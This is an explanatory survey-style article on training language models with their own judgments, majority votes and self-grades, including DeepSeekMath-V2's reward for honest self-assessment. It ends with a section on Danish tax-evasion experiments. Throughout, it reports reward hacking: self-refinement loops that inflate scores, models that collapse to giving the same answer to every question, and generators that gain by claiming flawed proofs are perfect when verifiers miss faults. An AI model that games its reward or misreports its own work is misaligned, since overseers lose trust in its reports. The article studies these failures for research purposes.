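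Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that much self-preference is justified on tasks with checkable answers. On MATH problems where only one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. When their own answers were wrong, larger models were more likely than small ones to choose them anyway, though reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. A strong judge may therefore be least useful on the few problems where its policy most needs correcting.

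The bias also varies with the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little sign that the four models tested resisted machine-verified corrections to their own drafts. Disguising authorship helps only partly. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), changing surface features such as word choice made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but they could still recognize their own answers by the opinions expressed. Using a related model as judge may not avoid the problem either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge image descriptions, reports signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

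These experiments mostly compare a model's text with someone else's. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, all the answers come from the same model, so if the judge overrates them all equally, that doesn't change which ones it prefers. The bias can still do damage if the judge favours the most typical of its own answers, or if it misses a mistake because it lacks the same knowledge it lacked when it made the mistake.

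### When one model writes and judges

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's scores stay in line with human judgment as it revises its work. GPT-3.5 rewrote each of 23 college application essays five times, using scores and comments from another instance of itself. Three people graded each version on the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. The human graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human scores for its later versions rose.

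No weights changed in this experiment, so the cause was in the conversation. A third instance of GPT-3.5, given each essay alone, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when writer and judge received different numbers of earlier drafts. Yuan and colleagues' judge also receives one answer at a time, which should protect it from this failure. Judging answers one at a time doesn't protect against changes in the weights, which were enough to make wrong answers more convincing in the 2026 experiment with Qwen3 models on school mathematics described earlier.

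### Self-judging in a production model

Meta's papers describe research models, but DeepSeek trained its 2026 flagship, DeepSeek-V4, partly on the model's own judgments. It used a small set of human annotations to anchor those judgments, much as Yuan and colleagues used human rankings. Such annotations can set a judge's initial standard, but developers need new annotations to check whether the judge still applies that standard to answers from a later, much-changed policy.

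## Rewarding the answer a model gives most often

Majority voting treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct and rewards only answers that match it, so it needs neither a judge nor human annotations. A program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same, so most experiments use mathematics or science questions with short final answers. The method relies on the fact that correct answers tend to agree while wrong ones vary, which often makes the most frequent answer more accurate than a single attempt.

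### Gains from voting and from confidence

TTRL, the best-known version, trains a model on the questions it will later be tested on, without showing it the answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite its result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single answers were right more often than its majority answers had been before, so it had learned more than to give its old majority answers every time.

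The vote may not explain the whole gain on this model and benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In another study, the model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems when given 60% of their text, so it had probably seen many of them before. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

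Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same model but tested it on different problems from those it trained on. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 harder problems from the DAPO collection. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy with all three sets. With MATH and AIME, the peak was about as high as with training on the true answers. With DAPO, it was 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training on the true answers.

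A related method rewards confidence instead of agreement. At each step of writing, a language model gives a probability to every fragment of text in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer. For a vocabulary of V fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the score at one step is

-log V - (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_V)/V.

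With only two fragments, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61. Greater certainty always raises the score, without limit, whether or not the answer is right.

Self-certainty can still produce gains close to those from voting. In results that Wilson and colleagues collected from earlier work, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 60.9% on two mathematics benchmarks before training. Training raised the average to 70.2% with self-certainty, 72.8% with voting and 73.1% with true answers.

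### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Longer training can undo these gains. On DAPO, the model Shafayat and colleagues trained peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then got much worse while its reward jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under the reward, because a model's answers always match if it gives the same one to every question.

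In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by voting on science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed in a similar way after about 500 steps. In one answer from step 846, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because only the final answer counted and all the samples agreed.

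The starting model made a large difference. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved under voting without later collapsing. Training that rewarded self-certainty collapsed in every setting. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse at mathematics under voting. The base version of that model improved under voting after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning.

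Other studies report similar declines. Gupta and Joshi describe a run where the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy on its training questions fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. One group tested several rewards on large training sets, each based on the model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and all of them collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

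On small sets of questions, training by voting tends to stall instead. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Agreement soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Once all the answers to a question agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer changes the model. On a large training set, new questions keep producing disagreement, so training keeps pushing the model towards a common answer.

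Voting raised this model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 7.5% to 22.1%, whereas training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% overstates how much correct labels would help on new questions, because the model had trained on the answers to the test itself. On MATH-500 the gap was smaller, 80.4% against 90.8%, probably in large part because the questions are easier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

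More votes can make majority-vote labels less accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority of 65 answers is then right only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that in such cases the chance of a correct label shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows.

Average scores can hide part of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models trained by voting lost 21.6% of the problems between them and newly learned only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model gives its usual answer more consistently. It scores better on questions where that answer is right, but on the rest it loses the correct answers it used to find occasionally.

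### A wrong label with mostly right rewards

Voting can work even when many labels are wrong, because a wrong label can still give most answers the correct reward. At the start of one TTRL run, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. One answer is correct, two share the same wrong value, and the other 13 are wrong in 13 different ways. The shared wrong value becomes the label, so those two answers wrongly earn 1 and the correct answer wrongly earns 0. The other 13 answers earn 0, as they should, so 13 of the 16 rewards are correct.

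The voted rewards match the true rewards for 81% of the answers, but that figure makes voting look better than it is, because the two sets of rewards have a slightly negative correlation of about -0.1. Under the GRPO formula, voting gives each copy of the popular mistake an advantage of +2.65 and the correct answer -0.38, the same as the scattered wrong answers. True rewards would give the correct answer +3.87 and all the others -0.26. Training on this question alone with the voted rewards would therefore reinforce the mistake. If voting improves the model on questions like this one, the improvement has to come from training on other questions.

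Wilson and colleagues measured how much training on one prompt affects a model's output on others. Each update to the shared weights sums the gradients from a batch of prompts. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The first batch for Qwen3-4B contained 76 prompts on which the majority answer was wrong. They estimated that the update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

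### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues compare the update that voting produces with the one that true labels would produce on the same answers. They split the voting update into two parts:

voting update = (1 - β) × true update + E.

The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the true update that is missing from the update voting produces. The misdirection, E, is the part of the voting update at right angles to the true update. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate, but misdirection changes what the model learns.

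The size of the misdirection depends on whether the errors from different prompts point the same way. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of prompts. The correct signal has a common direction, since better reasoning on one problem tends to help on others, and in large batches it grows in proportion to the number of prompts. If R is the size of the misdirection relative to the true update, then

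R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB - 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B - 1)ρ_g].

Here B is the number of prompts in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. For a single prompt, s_e is the typical size of the misdirecting error and s_g is the typical size of the true gradient. Across prompts, ρ_e is the alignment of the errors and ρ_g is the alignment of the true gradients, where 0 means no common direction and 1 means complete alignment.

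The table shows R when 30% of labels are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.022, the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on prompts where the majority was right.

| Prompts in the batch | Errors with no common direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors aligned as closely as the true signal (ρ_e = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

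Larger batches remove almost all of the misdirection in the first case. In the second, it never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

The voting errors in Qwen3-4B resembled the first case. Their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. Wilson and colleagues also compared the expected updates from voting and from true labels in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, correcting for the random selection of prompts. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was indistinguishable from 1 in every model.

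They then reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, which left the expected direction of the update unchanged. By their formula, reversing 30% at random shrinks the expected update to 1 - 2 × 0.3, or 40%, of its size. But when they reversed a similar share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the direction changed. The cosine between the resulting update and the true one was 0.29 at 20% and -0.13 at about 31%, so at the higher share the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

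These results concern only the direction of one update, so random errors can still do harm over a full training run. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards reduced the final result by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points. Shrinkage alone can lower the final result when the number of training steps is fixed.

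The same comparison suggests why self-certainty is less dependable than voting. A reward for confidence favours the same kind of answer on every prompt, so its errors share a direction. With answer length held constant, the cosine between the self-certainty update and the true update was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 in the two Llama models.

### What true labels add

Although the two rewards gave nearly the same direction at each step, training on true labels gave better results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with each reward, on the same prompts in the same order, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with voting and by 26.2 with true labels. Accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Voting gave about nine tenths of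 the improvement from true labels in single answers, but about a quarter of it in the majority answer.

Voting corrected some majority answers on problems outside the training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest-level problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the 68 initially correct majority answers became wrong. The corrections must have come from training on other problems. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap between voting and training on true labels, so the gap probably isn't due to errors that would cancel out in larger batches.

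### How errors come to share a direction

Errors that cancel early in training can still lead to collapse later if they gradually become more alike. Wilson and colleagues compared errors from nine steps near the start of training. The average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the true signal, so the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance. Even a small common component can become important over hundreds of updates, because it adds up while the rest cancels.

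Giving the same answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. Suppose 0 wins the vote on several hard questions. Training on those labels makes 0 more probable, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, 0 can then win more votes on other questions too. This feedback would turn unrelated mistakes into the same mistake. It fits the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues observed, although neither group measured how closely errors aligned as the collapse began.

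Questions that a model never answers correctly may speed up this process. True rewards produce no signal on them, but voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues mostly left these questions out because they have no true update to compare with. When they included them for Qwen3-4B, the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the true update, although the expected direction stayed about the same. Shafayat and colleagues found that harder training sets led to earlier collapse. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept improving through three passes over the data and did about as well as a model trained with true labels on the full set. They could select the easy questions without knowing any answers, by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most.

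The two experiments also divided their data differently. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps of 256 prompts, or 6,656 prompts. The model trained on DAPO peaked after a similar amount of data, 6,400 to 9,600 prompts, but in batches of 16. That took at least 400 updates, so the model had far more chances to change its own labels. A batch of 16 is also too small for much cancellation within a single update, as the table shows.

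Fixing the labels in advance breaks the feedback loop between the model and its labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the model vote once on every question before training, then trained it against those stored labels. Training stayed stable, and the model performed comparably to one trained with ordinary voting. Under this scheme, a policy that answers 0 to everything earns reward only where the stored answer is 0. But the old labels fit the model less well as it changes. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model delivered 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for labels from the current one.

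Developers can also stop training before the collapse, but they need some correct answers to predict it, because they can't do so from the reward. Shafayat and colleagues found that answers to 1% of the DAPO dataset were enough. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so they could have used any one of them to decide when to stop.

### Adding outside evidence to the vote

Stopping early preserves the gains from voting, but correcting wrong labels requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) get this information by running code. A small verifier model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's final answer. In the best setting, an answer that passes counts as five votes and any other answer as one. In the example with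 16 answers, if only the correct answer passed, it would win by five votes to two and the label would be right.

This method outperformed plain voting in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. Several were smaller than the variation between runs, though chance is unlikely to explain 15 results in the same direction. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%, or one and a half more correct answers on average. With a verifier that judged the solutions without running code, the model scored 18.3%, so running code accounted for about half the gain.

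The evidence helped even though, according to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct. Extra votes let this weak evidence change a close result without overruling a strong majority, and Liao and colleagues found that discarding every answer that failed the check was less reliable. But performance got worse when the policy itself ran code while solving problems and training still rewarded the majority answer. Liao and colleagues suggest that mistakes in using the tool then mixed with mistakes in reasoning.

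A more dependable check made a much larger difference. In logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, a verifier can translate a proposed solution into formal constraints, and a solver can test whether they are consistent. The starting model solved 52.1% of these puzzles. Plain voting reduced this to 48.6%, while voting with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

Formal proofs can perform a similar role in mathematics. In JURY-RL, a method described by Gupta and Joshi, the answer that wins the vote is accepted only if it is proved in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For three models, JURY-RL's average results over nine benchmarks roughly matched those from training with true rewards. One model averaged 35.40 with JURY-RL and 35.56 with true rewards. Outside evidence doesn't have to cover every question, since true labels for a well-chosen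 fifth of the prompts prevented collapse in another study.

A valid proof doesn't guarantee a correct label. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a model must first translate the question and proposed answer into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. The JURY-RL pipeline had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. The effect on training depends on whether those errors are scattered or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

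## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding accurate self-assessment

A proof in ordinary language has no short final answer for a program to match, so majority voting cannot reward it, and translating it into Lean is hard. DeepSeek addressed this problem in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, which is rewarded partly for giving its own proofs the same grades a separate verifier would. Unlike in Africa and Ting's experiment, a higher self-grade therefore doesn't raise the reward by itself.

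### Training a verifier to give real reasons

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

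This reward didn't check the faults the verifier listed, so the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct score, invent a fault to justify it, and still earn the full reward. To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the proof's score. The verifier's new reward was its accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported only by invented faults earned nothing. On proofs held out of training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But these ratings also came from the meta-verifier, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

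Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *AdvancedMathBench* against expert judgments of university-level proofs. They trained one verifier on its verdicts alone and another on both its verdicts and its reasons. The first detected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, and they accepted nearly the same number of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the improvement amounts to fewer than five proofs.

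Kong and colleagues also found that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that adequately matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had inadequate explanations.

### What an honest grade earns

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when given outside criticism. But when it had to write and analyse a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore began rewarding it for assessing its own proofs accurately.

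In the final system, the generator writes a proof, an analysis of that proof, and a self-grade s′. If the verifier scores the proof s and the meta-verifier scores the analysis m, a correctly formatted response earns

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 - |s′ - s|) × m.

The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier fully accepts the analysis, so that m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Self-grade of 0 | Self-grade of 0.5 | Self-grade of 1 |
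|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A model earns no reward for calling its own worthless proof perfect, but up to 0.24 for admitting that the proof is worthless. Proof quality still matters more, since a proof with minor errors earns at least 0.38 even if the self-assessment earns nothing.

On hard problems, the self-assessment can matter more than its weight of 0.24 suggests. Suppose the generator writes four worthless proofs, rates one as worthless and rates the other three as perfect. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the accurately rated proof gets the same advantage as if it had been the only correct answer in the group. Problems that the generator cannot solve therefore still train it to recognise its failures.

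The prompt includes the scoring criteria and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The warning is true only when the verifier catches a false claim, and Shao and colleagues don't report whether it has any effect. If the generator detects a fatal flaw in its proof, claiming a score of 1 earns the self-assessment reward when the verifier misses the flaw, and claiming 0 earns it when the verifier finds the flaw. Honesty therefore earns more only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time, the same threshold as for a penalty of F = 1 in the audit formula.

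Some strong models would fall below that threshold on difficult proofs. In Kong and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of invalid proofs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 49.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9%. The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, so these rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs.

The meta-verifier slightly weakens the incentive to be honest. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, but an admission of failure earns full credit only if the meta-verifier confirms the faults. If honest admissions receive an average m of 0.8, the verifier must catch about 56% of the flaws for honesty to earn more than claiming the proof has none. Only the verifier's score discourages the generator from overlooking real faults, since the meta-verifier only discourages it from inventing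 them.

### How the scoring rule hides uncertainty

Even with a perfect verifier, the rule doesn't reward the generator for reporting its confidence. Suppose the generator assigns a 60% probability to a proof being perfect (a score of 1) and a 40% probability to it being worthless (a score of 0). The expected value of 1 - |s′ - s| is 0.6 for a self-grade of 1, 0.5 for a self-grade of 0.5, and 0.4 for a self-grade of 0. A self-grade of 1 is best because the median of the possible scores minimizes the average absolute error, and the median here is 1. Allowing a grade of 0.6 wouldn't help, since its expected value would be only 0.52.

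A rule based on squared error, 1 - (s′ - s)², would favour the mean. In the same example, a grade of 0.6 would earn an average of 0.76 and a grade of 1 would earn 0.60. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect the highest score by reporting its actual beliefs. Squared error has this property for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, whereas the absolute-error rule in effect rewards a verdict instead of a probability. With only three grades available, the generator would choose 0.5 under squared error, earning an average of 0.75. But 0.5 on DeepSeek's scale means a sound proof with minor errors, so that grade would describe neither possibility.

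This rule can inflate grades even when the generator's beliefs are accurate. Suppose it gives each of 100 proofs a 60% chance of being correct, and 60 of them are. It grades all of them 1, although their average score is 0.6. If it gives each a 40% chance and 40 are correct, it grades them all 0, which is 0.4 too low on average. Grades can therefore be too high on easier problems and too low on harder ones.

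Rewarding accurate grades can also distort the answers. *$V_1$* (2026) describes two failures in a system that trains one model to solve problems and rate its solutions, using known answers as the standard. In the first, the model rated everything 0.5 because that rating was never far wrong. To prevent this, the system rewarded a rating only if it was within 0.2 of the correct value. In the second, the model wrote trivially wrong solutions because they were easy to grade.

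DeepSeek's reward limits the second failure by giving most of the weight to proof quality, but it doesn't rule it out. A blank proof with an honest grade earns 0.24. Suppose a generator writes either perfect or worthless proofs and always grades them 1. Its average reward equals its success rate, so it would earn more on problems it solves less than 24% of the time by submitting a blank proof and grading it honestly. This incentive to give up comes from poor self-assessment, because if the generator graded its failures correctly, it would earn 0.24 for those too, and attempting the problem would always be better.

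### Contest results and later systems

For its hardest tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The final generator both wrote and checked the proofs. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

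When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. This is the most direct evidence that its self-assessment worked, but Shao and colleagues don't report how often it did this. They also don't compare the model with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell from the contest scores how much that reward contributed.

Other systems soon caught up. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that a far smaller model, combined with a search procedure, matched or exceeded DeepSeekMath-V2. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a perfect 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam. Its self-verification selected promising informal proofs, which guided an agent in writing formal proofs in Lean. A wrong self-grade could waste effort or discard a good idea, but it couldn't make an invalid proof count as correct.

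*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open NVIDIA system that works without a formal checker. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with official graders marking its proofs. The researchers largely copied DeepSeek's reward for reinforcement learning but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. A panel of models then checked the proofs. A system can therefore reach gold-medal level without being rewarded for accurate self-grades, provided that it has other ways to check its work. However, one of the system's three models had learned from examples containing self-evaluations, so its training still included some self-assessment.

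There is also evidence that learning to check answers helps a model solve problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training a model only to judge its own answers, using reference answers to determine the correct verdicts. The model's answers improved, and adding this training to ordinary training on problems improved them further. Unlike in DeepSeek's later training, the correct verdicts did not depend on another model's judgment.

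### How independent is the verifier?

DeepSeek's generator started each iteration as a copy of the latest verifier. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and verify proofs. The two may therefore miss the same flaws.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in using the same weights to write and grade answers. The first is that the network can raise its reward by grading more leniently instead of writing better answers, and may end up approving almost everything. DeepSeek avoided this by training the verifier and generator in turn, so changes to the generator did not directly change the verifier scoring it. The second danger, which remains when the two models start from the same weights, is that the verifier may be most likely to overrate the answers the generator produces most easily.

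Human labels initially limited the damage from shared errors, but in the last two iterations an automated procedure replaced them. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis contained a confirmed fault, the label was 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't say how often.

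Repeated checking works well for faults that a verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of fault, more analyses don't help, so the proof receives a label of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept the same error.

A related model can grade proofs too generously, and a stricter scoring rule can partly correct this. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a test in which another DeepSeek model graded each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for a set of hard problems 64 times. The average score was 73.8, which was 11.9 points above the human rating. When a proof instead received 0 if any of its 64 gradings gave it 0, the score fell to 57.7, or 4.2 points below the human rating. Some gradings had evidently caught serious errors that averaging hid, although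 the stricter rule probably rejected some good work too.

Moshkov and colleagues found that models with a common origin can still catch each other's mistakes if their later training differs. They tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 300 proofs, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the reference. The strictest version, trained on examples generated with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted eight of the proofs the jury considered incorrect, or 4.5%. A version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those eight, reducing the rate to 1.1%. The original model rejected only two.

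Because every judgment had to be favourable, the two-version panel also rejected 81.3% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. In a search, most such rejections only cause delay, since a good proof stays in the pool for revision, but in training they could teach the generator that valid arguments are wrong. Requiring unanimity still didn't catch every error. All three versions gave one proof full marks in all 24 judgments, even though a counterexample disproved its conclusion.

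Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, a panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel accepted 44% of a model's wrong answers before that model's self-judged training and 55% afterwards.

At the 2026 Olympiad, the official human graders gave NVIDIA's proofs 30 points. NVIDIA's own verifiers and the jury of outside models had both estimated about 32. Both groups of models gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the human graders scored at one point out of seven each. The overall error was small, but comparing the two groups of models would not have revealed it, because they agreed.

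## Tax returns in Denmark and the effect of third-party reporting

A tax office can check much of a return against figures the taxpayer did not supply. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and a computer matches these third-party reports with the return. A large Danish experiment in 2007 and 2008 measured how much people underreported income that was covered by such reports and income that was not. Its results help explain why people pay as much tax as they do.

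### The Allingham-Sandmo model and its puzzle

In the Allingham-Sandmo model of 1972, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, given the chance of an audit and the penalty for cheating. If the tax office detects hidden income, which happens with probability p, the taxpayer owes the evaded tax plus a fine of θ times that amount. Hiding income therefore raises the taxpayer's expected income whenever p is below 1/(1 + θ), the same threshold as for a self-grading model, with θ in place of F. The tax rate does not affect the threshold because it scales the gain and the fine equally. People who dislike risk will hide less, but they still gain by hiding a little because the risk from hiding a very small amount is negligible.

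At the time of the experiment, Danish officials audited 4.2% of individual returns. If that were the chance of detection, the fine would have to be about 23 times the evaded tax to make evasion unprofitable on average. Officials seldom imposed fines, because they found it hard to distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. The model predicts widespread cheating under these conditions, yet Danes declared nearly all their income.

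Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) argue in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* that most taxpayers are unable to cheat successfully. The audit rate is a poor guide to the chance of detection when a computer already checks every return against third-party reports. Many economists concluded instead that taxpayers were unwilling to cheat, out of guilt, patriotism or respect for social norms.

### How matching changes the calculation

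Kleven and colleagues let the probability of detection depend on how much income a taxpayer hides. Let ε be its elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when hidden income rises by 1%. A risk-neutral taxpayer then stops hiding income at the point where

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1.

The elasticity matters because hiding one more krone also makes the tax office more likely to find the rest. Suppose a worker has wages of 95, which the employer reports, and cash earnings of 5, which nobody reports. The tax rate is 40% and there is no fine. If the worker hides only the cash, the chance of detection is 4%, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 × 0.96 = 1.92. If the worker also hides 1 of the wages, the mismatch raises the chance of detection to 99% and the expected gain falls to 0.02. At that same 99%, hiding all 100 would bring an expected gain of only 0.40.

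The model therefore predicts that this worker will declare the wages, even with few audits and no fines, and hide the cash. In the break-even formula, honesty without a penalty requires an audit of every case. Matching comes close to that for wages but does not check the cash.

The effect of third-party reporting depends on the third party not helping the taxpayer cheat. An employer and a worker can agree to report a lower wage, although Kleven and colleagues expect such agreements to break down in large firms that keep verifiable records. Small firms and businesses that work off the books can sustain them more easily. In the Danish data, working for a firm with fewer than ten employees was associated with a three-percentage-point higher chance that auditors would correct a return, after controlling for other characteristics.

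### The Danish experiment

The experiment covered 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 employees, a group that also included pensioners and the unemployed. SKAT, the Danish tax authority, randomly assigned about half of the sample to a thorough audit of the returns they filed in 2007. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have prompted one. Taxpayers didn't know when they filed that an audit was coming, and SKAT didn't tell them afterwards that it was part of a study. Inspectors checked every line of the audited returns, and the audits took up 21% of SKAT's auditing resources that year.

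A second stage tested the effect of threatening an audit on employees from both groups. In spring 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, SKAT sent a randomly chosen third of them a letter saying that it would certainly audit their next return. Another third received a letter saying that SKAT would audit half of the people in their group, and the rest received no letter.

The Danish filing system made it possible to separate the two kinds of income. SKAT collects third-party reports early in the year and sends each taxpayer a return with those figures already filled in. The taxpayer can leave it unchanged or correct it.

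The table gives averages per taxpayer in the audited group, weighted to represent the whole country. The rate is the understatement as a percentage of the income reported.

| Type of income | Reported (kroner) | Understatement found (kroner) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party reported, net | 195,969 | 536 | 0.3% |
| Self-reported, net | 10,069 | 3,719 | 37% |
| Self-reported, before deductions and losses | 20,102 | 3,183 | 16% |
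| Self-employment, third-party reported | 1,164 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Self-employment, self-reported | 9,234 | 1,075 | 12% |

Self-reported income made up 5% of net income but accounted for 87% of the understatement. The journal version of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), also reports that evasion was close to zero on third-party reported income and substantial on the rest.

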